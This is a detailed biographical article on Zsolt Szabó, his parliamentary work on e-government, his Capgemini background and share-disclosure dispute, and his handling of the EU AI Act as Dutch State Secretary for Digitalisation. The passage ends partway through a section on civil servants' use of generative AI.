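# Zsolt Szabó: career, appointment for the PVV and record as Dutch State Secretary for Digitalisation

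## Who is Zsolt Szabó, and what did he do before he joined the government?

Zsolt Szabó, born in Amsterdam on 24 November 1961, is a Dutch IT executive and politician who served as State Secretary for Digitalisation and Kingdom Relations from 2 July 2024 to 3 June 2025. He held the post for the PVV after a long career in another party, the VVD. His portfolio included artificial intelligence, and the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk, came into force during his term.

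A Dutch state secretary is a junior minister who runs part of a ministry and answers to parliament for it. Government pages in English sometimes use the title "minister". The VVD, or People's Party for Freedom and Democracy, is a conservative-liberal party that favours business and free markets. The PVV, or Party for Freedom, is Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party. Both sat in the cabinet that Dick Schoof led from July 2024, and the PVV was the largest partner.

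### From consultancy to parliament

Szabó has a degree in political science from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where he studied from 1982 to 1987 (Szabó, 2024, *Curriculum Vitae*). From 1988 to 2000 he worked at the IT services company CMG (Computer Management Group) as an organisational consultant and associate director. In 2000 he joined the board of Openet Telecom, an Irish firm that sold software to telecom companies around the world, and left in 2001.

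In 2003 he became director of information policy for the public sector at the Ministry of the Interior, where his directorate made policy on how public bodies handle data and IT. The Eerste Kamer's official summary of his career, *Zsolt Szabó*, dates the job from April to June of that year. On 3 June 2003 he took a seat for the VVD in the lower house, and by September he was questioning ministers about the field he had just worked in. He remained an MP until 30 November 2006, as the party's first spokesman on digitalisation and public services, and also on development cooperation and defence.

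Wilders was then Szabó's colleague in the VVD. *Actieprogramma Elektronische Overheid* (2003), the lower house's report on a debate about electronic government, lists both men under the VVD, Szabó as a full member of the interior committee and Wilders as a substitute. *Actieprogramma Elektronische Overheid* (2004), on a debate a year later, lists Wilders as a group of his own.

### De Belgen voorbij

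Szabó's best-known work as an MP is *De Belgen voorbij* ("Past the Belgians"), a report that the VVD put online in 2003. According to Computable, a Dutch trade magazine for IT professionals, he argued that nobody was steering the government's use of IT and that its projects were too scattered to make progress. He proposed centralising all public services on a single virtual infrastructure by 2010, with one government counter for citizens and perhaps one card per person, valid for different services.

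Belgium was the model because it had put e-government under the prime minister, set up a federal IT department and begun to record citizens' data only once. In Szabó's most concrete example, the tax office could combine the files the state already held, process the data automatically and send the result to the citizen, who would check it and approve it with an electronic signature. Initiatives of this kind had reportedly brought Belgium hundreds of millions in extra tax revenue. Computable observed that the plan had a timetable up to 2010 but no concrete measures to carry it out. Szabó replied that he was waiting for a report from the Interior Ministry, and that the debate on it would be the time to raise his ideas.

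He made much the same case in committee on 24 September 2003, the Tweede Kamer reported. He said that putting information online was useful but did not guarantee effectiveness, and that the government should first fix its own back-office IT. He wanted a Dutch version of the Belgian *kruispuntbank* ("crossroads bank"), a system that links registers so that one agency can retrieve data another already holds, within the cabinet's term. He also asked who in the cabinet was coordinating this work. Thom de Graaf, the minister for administrative renewal, thought it undesirable to make one minister responsible for all IT policy, since IT served every department. He thought clear working agreements would achieve more.

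That disagreement continued through the next year. In early February 2004, MPs held their first debate on De Graaf's modernisation programme, *Andere overheid* ("A different government"). Computable, which described Szabó as the driving force in parliament behind the single card, reported that he asked for an immediate halt to agencies' separate identity-checking schemes and a date for the card's introduction. De Graaf agreed to neither. He supported the "fundamental idea" of a card but would not write off what departments had already developed, and he thought a single standard was a poor fit for a decentralised state. Szabó called the result insufficient.

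Two weeks later, on 19 February, Szabó introduced two motions (Tweede Kamer, 2004). In one, he asked for a timetable for a law under which citizens and companies would supply their data only once. From 1 January 2007, agencies with access to the state's registers would no longer be allowed to ask them for the same data again. In the other, he asked for a single electronic identity card, by the same date, for every public service that needs proof of identity. He warned that people would otherwise have a "digital bunch of keys", with a separate password for every application.

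His argument in the chamber was mostly about money. A card for the health service alone would cost about €60 million, he said, excluding related costs, and the government was preparing at least four such cards. He did not calculate the saving, but if every card cost as much as the health card, replacing four with one would save €180 million. The "hundreds of millions" he mentioned later in the debate must therefore also have included the systems behind the cards.

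De Graaf's objections were practical. Dutch nationals, asylum seekers and citizens of other EU countries have different legal positions and would probably each need their own type of card. International treaties ruled out replacing the driving licence. The government could not force companies to accept the card, and agencies would have to reorganise their back offices before anyone could use it. He was also aiming for 2007 but would not commit to the date. Parliament voted to hold him to it anyway. Computable reported that both motions passed by a wide majority, with support from the Christian Democrats, Labour, the populist LPF and De Graaf's own party, D66.

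In the committee debate of 3 November 2004, Szabó pressed further, asking for an overview of every card in preparation, including the European driving licence and health insurance card, and a list of the first services that would stop asking for the same data twice. He also asked who would run DigiD, the national login for public services, then on trial in the city of Enschede. According to the Tweede Kamer's account, De Graaf replied that municipalities would move at different speeds and that the fastest should not have to wait for the slowest. The minister added that the Netherlands was outperforming Belgium in international comparisons, which somewhat undercut the title of Szabó's report.

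In these years Szabó expected that the Netherlands would soon introduce electronic signatures and identity cards with biometric features such as fingerprints and iris scans, partly because international legislation was moving in that direction. His view of the card was close to government policy. De Graaf told the same meeting that the intention was to put biometric features on the electronic identity card, though the cabinet had not yet decided. The minister was more worried that people would choose a passport if the card became too expensive.

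His last big debate on the subject came on 6 September 2006, over a bill to introduce the *burgerservicenummer*, a single personal number for use across government. Szabó backed the bill in broad terms, as a step towards asking people for their data only once, but spent much of his speech on safeguards. He reminded the Tweede Kamer that *De Belgen voorbij* had made strict respect for privacy law a condition of modernisation, and he wanted an explanation short enough to repeat to people in the street. He objected that the bill would let the government extend the use of the number to outside organisations by decree, a decision he thought too important to take without parliament. When another MP asked whether companies should be able to use the number in their own administration, he admitted that his party had not decided.

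He was "extraordinarily disappointed" by the online overview that came with the bill. It would show citizens which categories of data each agency held and which agencies exchanged them, but not what was happening to their own file. From enquiries his party had made, he understood that people might wait six to eight years to see that. He asked for a paper version for those without internet access, and for one desk where anyone could report an error without first working out which agency had made it. He also held up his health insurance card, which already carried the word "burgerservicenummer" although parliament had yet to pass the law.

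He was also sceptical about carrying it all out. He said he knew from working in the IT business how hard it was to get two adjoining rooms to use the same standards. Less than four months before the deadline in his motion, he was still asking when every resident would have an electronic identity card. He left parliament a month before the deadline.

### The argument over open source

Szabó was more of an outlier on open-source software (software whose code anyone may inspect, change and share). The government had a programme to promote it and open standards (published formats that let different programs exchange data), and several parties wanted more. In the 2003 debate, Boris van der Ham of D66 asked the ministers what objection they would have to making open source the rule from 2006, with exceptions only for those who could justify them.

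On 3 June 2004 parliament's education committee discussed a seven-year project to bring computers into schools. According to the Tweede Kamer's condensed report of the meeting, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT) in het onderwijs* (2004), Szabó compared computers to pens and rulers. He said the "pencil cases" had now reached the schools and asked what came next. He then turned to a letter in which the state secretary for education, Medy van der Laan, had praised open source for its reliability, security and durability, and for lowering costs and dependence on suppliers. He called the letter a "hosanna story" and asked what evidence she had for each claim.

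He said that well-known research firms had found the opposite, and that a buyer who wants to save money has to consider running costs, compatibility, support, liability and whether staff will accept the software, as well as the purchase price. Van der Laan conceded that open source was no miracle cure. She said she knew too little about recent developments to answer immediately and promised a written reply. Some accounts of Szabó's career say he warned against "OSS fetishism", but the phrase does not appear in the committee's report.

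A year later he sounded milder, telling Computable he was glad that open source was no longer the "holy grail" and stirred up less emotion among officials and politicians. He said the VVD wanted to encourage open source, but the best application should win, even if it was commercial, so long as no supplier abused a monopoly. He was stricter about open standards, which he wanted applied to every government project. Only a small part of the tax office's applications met them, and he thought people who incurred costs because those applications did not work on their systems should be able to bill the tax office. Arda Gerkens of the Socialist Party disagreed with him about open source, arguing that it made projects better, safer and cheaper and that policymakers did not understand why.

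After he had left, the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded, following a 2010 motion by Gerkens, that the government should not expect large savings from open source. This is weaker support for Szabó than it appears, because parliamentary committees complained, as Computable reported, that the auditors had counted almost nothing but licence fees, and Szabó himself had argued in 2004 that the purchase price decides very little.

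### Capgemini and the side posts

Szabó worked at Capgemini, the French IT services and consulting group, from March 2007 to June 2024. He was Vice-President Business Innovations, worked on digital services, and sat on the public-sector management team of the Dutch subsidiary. A division of this kind sells IT to public bodies and depends on government contracts for its revenue, and in his new post he would help decide how the state uses IT. This background contributed to a dispute over his business interests when he entered the government.

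He also held several related side posts. From 2010 to 2024 he was vice-chairman of ECP, a platform where government, companies, universities, schools and civil-society groups work together on the digital society. Over the same years he chaired the board of Stichting Infofilter, a foundation that tries to reduce the annoyance of unsolicited telemarketing and that ran the Dutch do-not-call register until 1 July 2021. From 2008 to 2011 he sat on the supervisory board of Wallie-Card, a prepaid card that young people could use to pay for online games, and from 2014 to 2018 he sat on the advisory board of Hungarian Business Networks.

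His work for the VVD was unpaid and began earlier. As international secretary on the national board from 1998 to 2002, he managed relations with liberal parties abroad. The VVD's integrity committee later nominated him as a confidential adviser, someone members can approach about misconduct, and he held that role from 2015 to 2024. The party gave him its Thorbecke medal, and Hungary awarded him the Knight's Cross of its Order of Merit. Szabó also lists a book, *Linkse & Rechtse ICT* ("Left-wing and right-wing ICT"), without a date or publisher, and trend reports on subjects including cloud computing, mobility and tax.

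In June 2024, the day before his hearing, Szabó explained in a letter why he wanted to be state secretary (Szabó, 2024, *Motivatie*). He began with *De Belgen voorbij*, the report from his first year in parliament, which he called an architecture document for better digital services to citizens and businesses. He then wrote that people had once seen digitalisation mainly as a good thing but were now more realistic about it, in Brussels too, and that much still had to be arranged around the technology, from ethics to resilience.

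## How did a VVD member come to serve for the PVV, and what was he put in charge of?

The PVV won the general election of November 2023 with 37 of the 150 seats in the lower house, more than twice as many as in 2021. It had supported a minority cabinet from 2010 to 2012 but had never joined a cabinet, so it had no former ministers. Wilders gave up his claim to the premiership in March 2024 because he lacked support from the parties he was negotiating with. The PVV, the VVD, the farmers' party BBB and the new conservative party New Social Contract (NSC) agreed on an "extra-parliamentary" cabinet, which was supposed to keep some distance from the four parties and leave room for people outside politics. Schoof, a senior civil servant without a party, would lead it.

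The leader of each party nominated people for that party's posts. According to Van Zwol's *Verslag* (2024), the final report of the official who put the cabinet together, the PVV received five of the fifteen ministers under Schoof and four of the thirteen state secretaries. Six of those nine people had already represented the party in parliament. Marjolein Faber, the new asylum minister, had been a PVV senator for twelve years, and Barry Madlener, the infrastructure minister, was one of the party's first MPs. Faber was a last-minute replacement for the party's first choice, according to Metropoolregio Amsterdam's *Profielen bewindspersonen* (2024), a set of profiles of the new cabinet. The other three were outsiders. Dirk Beljaarts, the minister of economic affairs, had run the trade association for hotels and restaurants, and Ingrid Coenradie became a state secretary for justice. Szabó was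 put in charge of digitalisation and of Kingdom relations, meaning the government's dealings with the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom.

### What "PVV" means in his case

When Wilders nominated Szabó on 13 June 2024, Szabó had spent more than two decades in and around the VVD and was still one of its confidential advisers. He gave up his VVD membership as soon as the PVV asked him, according to *Staatssecretaris moet knopen rond AI doorhakken*, an article on Gemeente.nu, a Dutch news site for local government.

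Szabó could not have swapped his VVD membership for membership of the PVV, whose only member in 2024 was Wilders. The party is legally an association, but Wilders founded it with a foundation he controlled and had never admitted anyone else. The PVV's MPs and senators were not members either, so Faber, despite her years in the senate, had the same formal status as Szabó.

The Eerste Kamer's official profile of Szabó nonetheless lists "Partij: PVV". A list of posts on the government's publication site, Officiële bekendmakingen, makes the meaning clearer, because it puts a party in brackets after each post and a dash after Schoof's. The label records which party filled the post and is not evidence that Szabó had adopted Wilders's views on immigration or Islam. He signed up to the four-party coalition agreement, which was narrower than the PVV's programme. Between 17 and 19 June, Van Zwol and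 Schoof met every candidate and checked that each would join without reservation on the basis of that agreement.

Szabó also cited that agreement in his letter of 19 June. He wrote that it covered the issues he raised in the letter, from ethics to resilience, and that he had therefore "not hesitated" when the PVV asked him to take on the subject. He gave a similar reason for accepting Kingdom relations: he had visited the Caribbean islands as an MP and was glad that the four parties called that part of the Kingdom valuable. Both reasons concern the job, and a VVD nominee could have given the same ones.

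### The hearing of 20 June

The next day he appeared before the lower house, the Tweede Kamer. Hearings with future ministers were new in the Netherlands. In a later Tweede Kamer debate about whether to keep them, the D66 MP Joost Sneller said they had been meant for questioning candidates on their suitability. Cynthia Kroet's Euronews article *Incoming Dutch far-right digital minister to prioritise AI* called it a confirmation hearing, but MPs could not vote to confirm or reject candidates.

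Szabó's main theme was centralisation, which he had brought to parliament in 2003. He said that policy on AI and cloud computing had to be centralised, without conflicting local or regional policies or a different policy for each ministry. He added that the results of the AI coalition the Netherlands had started years before "have not been optimal". He also thought it inevitable that the government would use AI to carry out policy and serve the public. According to Gemeente.nu, he said AI would spread into even the smallest parts of digital government in the coming years.

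Early in his term, Szabó wanted to discuss how the government used AI in critical areas such as social security. "Fundamental rights should never be compromised because of the use of algorithms," he told MPs. He wanted to stop the use of discriminatory algorithms and referred to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly because of an algorithm that selected applications for checking. He said this must not happen again, and that preventing it would also increase trust in the government.

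The third Rutte cabinet resigned over this scandal in January 2021. The fourth, which Szabó and his colleagues were about to replace, fell over asylum policy in July 2023, as Metropoolregio Amsterdam also records. Kroet mistakenly attributed the fourth cabinet's collapse to the scandal.

Szabó made headlines by saying that "IT isn't left-wing or right-wing". This was a convenient position for someone who had just moved from a liberal party to the far right's list of nominees, but slightly odd given that he had written a book called "Left-wing and right-wing ICT". He acknowledged that some issues were political and that fake news could become a political discussion, but said it was necessary to keep the subject neutral. He did not say how a state secretary would do that with disinformation, where people disagree about what counts as false and who should decide.

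He gave his weakest answer when MPs asked how Dutch digital policy related to the EU's. He replied that he came from the corporate world and was not yet up to speed. The post included representing the Netherlands in European digital negotiations, and the AI Act would come into force six weeks later. His predecessor, Alexandra van Huffelen of D66, had regularly attended EU telecom ministers' meetings.

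Szabó was asked about his nationality because he has Hungarian roots and Wilders had long criticised politicians with two passports. He said he had only Dutch nationality, and the matter seems to have ended with that answer. The week before, Beljaarts, whose mother is Hungarian and who had been Hungary's honorary consul since 2015, had told Dutch media that he had renounced his Hungarian passport.

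### The islands

Szabó also had past PVV remarks about the Caribbean to explain. In 2007 Wilders, the PVV leader, said that the Netherlands Antilles, which then included most of the Dutch Caribbean islands, should be put up for sale on Marktplaats, a website for second-hand goods. About three years before Szabó's nomination, a PVV MP told parliament that it was time for the islands to manage by themselves. Early reports had said that an NSC politician would take Kingdom relations, and the change to a PVV nominee was unwelcome on the islands.

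Asked about the Marktplaats remark, Szabó again pointed to the coalition agreement and the word "valuable". He said he would act on the agreement, not on earlier statements, according to Saba News' *New state secretary aims to “optimise” kingdom relations*. "At home, we always say 'and let's just keep going'," he told MPs. He neither defended nor condemned the remark. He promised to do everything he could to "optimise" relations, and to look for a plane ticket as soon as he had spoken to his civil servants. Van Huffelen, who was still in office, said she was very happy to hear it.

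The other objection was that he hardly knew the islands. Curaçao Chronicle's *Ferenc Zsolt Szabó appointed as State Secretary for Digitalization and Kingdom Relations* said that his apparent lack of connections there raised questions, since his background was in IT and development cooperation. His visits as an MP do little to counter this, because the last was more than seventeen years earlier and the Netherlands Antilles had since ceased to exist. In 2010 Curaçao and Sint Maarten became separate countries within the Kingdom, as Aruba already was, while Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba became part of the Netherlands itself.

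### Capgemini and the undisclosed shares

Szabó clearly had experience in digitalisation. The worry was that he had gained much of it at Capgemini, which Gemeente.nu described as one of the government's leading IT suppliers.

According to Van Zwol, Szabó had ended his employment at Capgemini, and the company had fixed the sums it still owed him for his work so that they would not depend on its later business. He had also placed his business interests, including a portfolio of shares, in a foundation. The general rules required candidates who left their main job to end any agreement about returning to it as well. The board of such a foundation had to be independent of the owner and could not include relatives.

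These rules take away an owner's control over the shares but don't reveal what the shares are. The same document gives far more detail about Folkert Idsinga, the NSC state secretary for tax, including some rented garages and a company that grows algae. It also gives more detail about Vincent Karremans, a state secretary for health whose partner was about to join a medical practice. Where necessary, the health minister would co-sign papers that touched on that interest. Van Zwol mentions no comparable arrangement for papers that touched on Capgemini.

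Idsinga's case raised the issue again. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66)* (2024) contains questions about his holdings and about ministers who did not make their business interests public. Idsinga answered on 1 November 2024 and resigned the same day. Three days later Jimmy Dijk, the leader of the Socialist Party, put eight questions to several other cabinet members, including Szabó.

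In his answer of 6 January 2025, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dijk (SP)* (2025), Szabó agreed that ministers should avoid both conflicts of interest and the appearance of them. He said the cabinet had carefully followed the standard procedure when it took office, and that this had ruled out any "objectified risk" of such an appearance. When Dijk asked whether cabinet policy could affect Szabó's interests, he replied by describing how the foundations worked. He accepted that disclosure contributes to transparency, but said the rules also had to protect the privacy of ministers and their families and keep public office attractive. He would not agree to share everything with parliament, including holdings worth less than €25,000.

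Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch State Secretary for Kingdom Relations Faces Scrutiny Over Financial Transparency* (2025) reported the refusal the next day, with a sharp comment from Lousewies van der Laan, the director of Transparency International in the Netherlands, who thought that people in public office should disclose their interests or turn down the post. The newspaper slightly overstated Szabó's answer when it wrote that he had confirmed interests in Dutch and American companies. Dijk had sent one list of questions to the whole group, and Szabó answered yes when asked whether "you" had interests in Dutch "and/or" American companies. Van Zwol mentions Dutch and American shares for Faber and American shares for Vicky Maeijer, another PVV state secretary, but gives no countries for Szabó.

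Another reply to the same questions, which the Tweede Kamer published in the same series, has identical wording in places, so Szabó's refusal largely stated the cabinet's position. The cabinet conceded that its framework dated from 2002 and promised to review it before the next government took office.

There is no sign that he broke a rule, so his defence holds on that point. But under the procedure, MPs had to trust that somebody had checked. Without a list of the shares, they could not see for themselves whether a decision about cloud suppliers, for example, affected a company in which he had invested. The rules allowed him to keep the list private, and nothing in his answer suggests that they stopped him from publishing it.

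### What he was in charge of

King Willem-Alexander swore in the cabinet on 2 July 2024. Szabó joined the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations under Judith Uitermark, a former judge and member of NSC. The Eerste Kamer's *Portefeuilleverdeling Kabinet Schoof* lists many tasks for him, but it also divides digital policy across much of the cabinet.

| Member of the cabinet | Digital responsibilities |
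|---|---|
| Zsolt Szabó, Interior (PVV) | National digitalisation strategy; EU and international digital policy; rules for AI and algorithms; the government's own IT and digital security; digital services; identity documents and the population register; open data |
| Dirk Beljaarts, Economic Affairs (PVV) | Digital economy and infrastructure; telecoms; the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure |
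| David van Weel, Justice (VVD) | Cybersecurity; the AP, the data protection authority |
| Teun Struycken, state secretary at Justice (NSC) | Protection of personal data; copyright |
| Fleur Agema, Health (PVV) | Digitalisation and AI in health care |
| Gijs Tuinman, state secretary at Defence (BBB) | IT in the armed forces |

Szabó was responsible for Logius, the agency that runs DigiD, the login system he had asked about as an MP. He was also responsible for passports, identity cards and reducing red tape for citizens. He shared the work on government openness with Uitermark, who was responsible for the Open Government Act while he oversaw the programme to implement it.

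The division of responsibilities was awkward in places. Van Weel was responsible for the AP, which also coordinates the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands, while Struycken was responsible for data protection and Szabó was the contact for the AP's work on algorithms. Social security, his first priority at the hearing, was mostly outside his control. He could set general rules for algorithms, but the agencies that pay unemployment benefits and state pensions came under the minister of social affairs, and childcare benefits came under a state secretary at Finance.

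Szabó was not responsible for all of Kingdom relations either. Uitermark coordinated the follow-up to the government's apology for slavery, and state secretaries at Social Affairs and Health kept responsibility for their own policies for Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba.

All this made his promise to centralise AI policy harder to keep than it sounded. Gemeente.nu called it tough talk from someone who, like Van Huffelen before him, had only coordinating powers. The association of Dutch municipalities did want a coordinated approach to AI, and researchers at NHL Stenden, a university of applied sciences, had found that only a quarter of municipalities had prepared for the AI Act. Corien Prins, who chaired the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an advisory body, said that if Szabó's colleagues took coordination to mean informing one another and not aligning their policies, everyone would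 lose except Big Tech. She also wanted Szabó to help public bodies move to open-source software, though his record on the subject gave little reason to expect it.

Because of this division of labour, four committees had to question Beljaarts, Szabó and Van Weel together in the debate on the 2025 digital budget on 11 November 2024, according to Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2024). A later government merged some of these tasks. Since 23 February 2026, according to the Eerste Kamer, one state secretary, Willemijn Aerdts of D66, has been responsible for the digital economy, telecoms and the RDI as well as the rules for AI.

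## What did he say and do about artificial intelligence and the AI Act?

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, a month after Szabó took office. It bans practices such as manipulative AI and the indiscriminate collection of face images from the internet. High-risk systems are legal, but the organisations that make and use them must meet requirements on matters such as data and risk management. These systems include AI in certain products that already need an outside inspection, such as medical devices, and about thirty uses in eight areas, including education and access to public services. Lighter rules require that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

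The Act left most other supervision to the member states. By 2 November 2024 each had to publish a list of its fundamental rights authorities, existing bodies that would get extra powers over high-risk AI. By 2 August 2025 each had to appoint market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems comply and can act against those that do not. Szabó was in office for the first deadline and left two months before the second.

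### Who would enforce the Act

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI) sent their final advice on supervision under the AI Act, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), to Beljaarts, Szabó and Struycken on 7 November 2024, after two interim versions. They wanted supervisors to sort out the Act's complexity among themselves rather than pass it on to the organisations they supervised. Inspectorates that already checked toys, lifts or medical devices would also check the AI in them. For the banned practices and the high-risk uses, they recommended a small group made up of the AP, the RDI, the transport inspectorate and the two financial supervisors.

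In some cases it was still unclear which supervisor would be responsible. If faulty AI in a factory machine made food unsafe, for example, it might be either the labour inspectorate or the food authority. The AP and the RDI also warned that supervisors could take on the new work only if they had enough money and staff.

Twelve days later, slightly after the deadline, Beljaarts, Szabó and Struycken's *Vaststelling autoriteiten voor de bescherming van de grondrechten onder de EU AI-verordening* (2024) provisionally named six fundamental rights authorities, the easier of the two lists. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights was included for its work on equal treatment, and the AP for its work on data protection. The other four oversee data protection within the courts: the procurator general at the Supreme Court, the president of the Council of State's judicial division, and the boards of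 two specialised appeal courts.

These bodies can demand the documentation of a high-risk system when they need it for their work, and can ask a market surveillance authority to have the system tested. The authority must also tell them about serious incidents. But according to the letter, their first tasks were expected to begin only on 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk rules were due to apply, and the cabinet was still considering whether to add other bodies. Much of the arrangement also depended on the market surveillance authorities, which the cabinet had still not chosen when Szabó left.

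A later government did not present its choice until 20 April 2026, when Aerdts proposed ten authorities in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026).

| Proposed authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AP | Most banned practices and transparency rules; most high-risk uses, including education, work, public benefits, policing and migration |
| RDI and the transport inspectorate (ILT) | Critical infrastructure; AI in products such as radio equipment and cable cars |
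| Financial markets authority (AFM) and central bank (DNB) | AI at financial institutions |
| Food and product authority (NVWA), labour inspectorate (NLA) and health inspectorate (IGJ) | AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court and president of the Council of State's judicial division | AI in the courts |

The RDI would be the central contact point and share coordination with the AP. Eight of the ten names were already in the November 2024 advice, so the government took more than seventeen months to reach a similar result. Nearly seven of those months fell in Szabó's term. He was responsible for the rules on AI, but the delay was not his alone. The letter on fundamental rights came from Beljaarts's ministry, and after Szabó left, the Schoof cabinet stayed on as a caretaker until February 2026 without presenting a choice. Aerdts wrote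 that the cabinet had chosen to design the system carefully and accepted that the Dutch implementing law would be late.

In April 2026 the bill was in a six-week public consultation and still had to go through official assessments, the cabinet, the Council of State and both houses of parliament. The government was still working out what supervision would cost, although the AP and the RDI had raised the matter in 2024, and it would not send the bill to parliament without full funding. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so companies and public bodies must obey it even without the Dutch law. But the Dutch authorities can enforce it only once that law takes effect.

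MPs from five parties responded with a long list of questions (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The VVD asked whether the Commission might reprimand the Netherlands for being late, and why the cabinet wanted to spread supervision so widely. JA21, a right-wing party, asked what the supervisors could do in the meantime and who would decide when two of them disagreed.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the AI omnibus, to make compliance easier. Aerdts expected the negotiations to postpone some of the Act's rules, which would make the Dutch delay less serious for those rules. The bans, however, had applied since February 2025.

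### Live facial recognition

One of those bans came up on 30 January 2025, a few days before it took effect, when Szabó discussed new technology with parliament's digital affairs committee. Six Dijkstra, an MP for the coalition party NSC, worried that his colleagues increasingly wanted live facial recognition in public places. An MP from the Christian Democratic CDA had recently tabled a motion about disorder at demonstrations, and Six Dijkstra feared a gradual shift from using the technology against terrorism to using it for ordinary public order. He asked Szabó to guarantee that both the government and companies would have to comply with the AI Act, and that people could remain anonymous in public.

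According to the transcript (Tweede Kamer, 2025), Szabó first replied that the Act added obligations but that the main law on facial recognition was the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which the AP enforced. Six Dijkstra pointed out that the AI Act had specific rules on live recognition. Szabó said he would need to come back to that later in the meeting.

He then finished his closing remarks without mentioning it. When Six Dijkstra reminded him, he apologised and gave a much clearer answer. He said that live facial recognition and other biometric identification in public were forbidden except in very specific cases, such as national security, and that the police could use it temporarily, for example to look for missing people or to prevent a terrorist attack.

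Six Dijkstra agreed but asked whether the cabinet would actively defend that limit. He said that he too found motorway blockades very irritating, but that they carried a maximum sentence of two months, whereas the Act referred to crimes punishable by at least four years. Szabó answered in one sentence, "We simply follow the AI Act."

With that answer, Szabó ruled out a looser Dutch policy, which was probably what Six Dijkstra most wanted to hear. He did not promise that the cabinet would argue against MPs who wanted more facial recognition, and he did not address enforcement, which had been part of the original question. His first answer was more useful on enforcement than it seemed, because the AP could already act under the GDPR, while its powers under the AI Act required a national law that was still not in place more than a year later.

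### AI that improves AI

Six Dijkstra had also feared that safety would lose out in an AI race between the United States and China. In the week of the debate, MPs were talking about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had reportedly built a competitive AI model for $6 million, and about a $500 billion American investment plan that President Trump had announced. Trump had also withdrawn his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. Six Dijkstra said that o3, a new OpenAI model, could already beat most software developers, and he thought it realistic that the next step would be AI that can improve AI. He doubted that people would always be able to foresee the consequences, and asked how Szabó judged the situation.

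Szabó said it was important for AI models to have safety guarantees. He was working on this with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which was writing an international AI strategy that he expected by the end of June 2025. He said he would pass on Six Dijkstra's points about the AI race and American safety policy.

Szabó did not mention AI that improves AI, or say what the Netherlands or Europe could do if American companies faced no safety rules at home. It is unclear whether he thought the risk far-fetched or considered it a matter for another ministry. The MP Six Dijkstra did not press him, and said at the end of the debate that he had no unanswered questions.

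The strategy reached parliament on 3 July 2026, a year later than Szabó had expected and under different ministers. The Government of the Netherlands' announcement, *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026), promised more AI diplomacy, new coalitions with like-minded countries and more European computing capacity. The shared risks it listed include dependence on a few non-European providers, cyberattacks and disinformation, but not AI that improves AI.

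The fall of the cabinet held up a response to researchers' fact sheets on Dutch autonomy in AI. Szabó and Beljaarts had both approved the letter, but according to Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025) it never went to parliament, and their successors had to approve it again.

Szabó told the committee that the AI summit in Paris was in his diary and that he would discuss European alternatives based on public values with his colleagues there. Computable also reported that he and Beljaarts would represent the cabinet at the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Both statements date from before the summit, so they do not confirm whether he attended or what he said there.

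### What he wanted from AI

He said far more about the benefits. In the January debate he said that AI might be used in nearly every government process. He said chatbots could answer people's questions outside office hours and relieve staff of routine work, while automation could speed up decisions and save money. He also said the government could analyse the large amounts of data it held on citizens to understand their individual needs and tailor services to them.

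The last idea is close to what Szabó had wanted since 2003, when he proposed that the tax office combine the files the state already held. It also carries a risk, since a system used to identify people who need help can also be used to flag people as suspicious. Szabó knew this, as he had brought up the childcare benefits scandal at his hearing. In January he said only in general terms that the government must limit and prevent harm to fundamental rights, and that MPs could count on him for that.

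He was most enthusiastic about brain implants. He advised the MPs to watch a video of Pager, a monkey that could play the computer game Pong with an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. He had learned about Pager from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which he called a "must read" for his civil servants because it showed how Americans thought about technology. He said that, if what he had heard was right, implants might let people think a million times faster, and a civil servant with one might not need a chatbot to help a caller. He thought the technology would go ahead, judging by the investment in it.

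A monkey playing Pong was weak evidence for this conclusion. Szabó also said that implants could affect people in a way that virtual reality, for example, did not, and he wanted to discuss them again after the Rathenau Institute, which studies technology and society, had published its report. But he did not want to rely only on such reports. He thought the government still gathered information about technology much as it had in the 1980s, by putting a general question to a research bureau.

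Szabó said that DeepSeek's methods might reduce the computing power and money that a Dutch AI facility needed, but only if the news reports were correct. He said it was too early for firm opinions and that nobody knew how the company had made its model. Either way, he thought the facility's main purpose would still be to build the expertise to develop and test advanced models.

The planned facility was an "AI factory", the EU's term for a supercomputer designed for AI together with a centre of expertise. Three ministries, including Szabó's, were exploring it in early 2025. He wanted the computer to serve the government as well as business. On 18 April he, Beljaarts and the education minister, Eppo Bruins, informed parliament about the plans and the funding (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief over uitkomsten verkenning AI-faciliteit in Nederland*, 2025).

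The project continued after the cabinet fell. The AI factory will be in Groningen and cost about €203 million, according to a December 2025 letter (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The EU is contributing €71.7 million, the Dutch state about €71 million and the region €60 million. The ministries expected the supercomputer to open in late 2027 or early 2028, and public bodies will be able to use it, as Szabó wanted. His former ministry is paying €2 million, about 1% of the total, while Economic Affairs and Defence are paying around €30 million each.

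### New rules for civil servants

Szabó had more direct influence over the government's own use of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The existing policy came from Van Huffelen. She told central government organisations that they could not in principle use tools such as ChatGPT without a contract where this risked breaking the law, unless both the supplier and the user could show that they complied (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2023). Before any use, organisations also had to assess data protection and the effects of the algorithm, then seek advice from the chief information officer and the data protection officer. Van Huffelen wrote that this was not a categorical ban, but many people in government evidently found it too restrictive.

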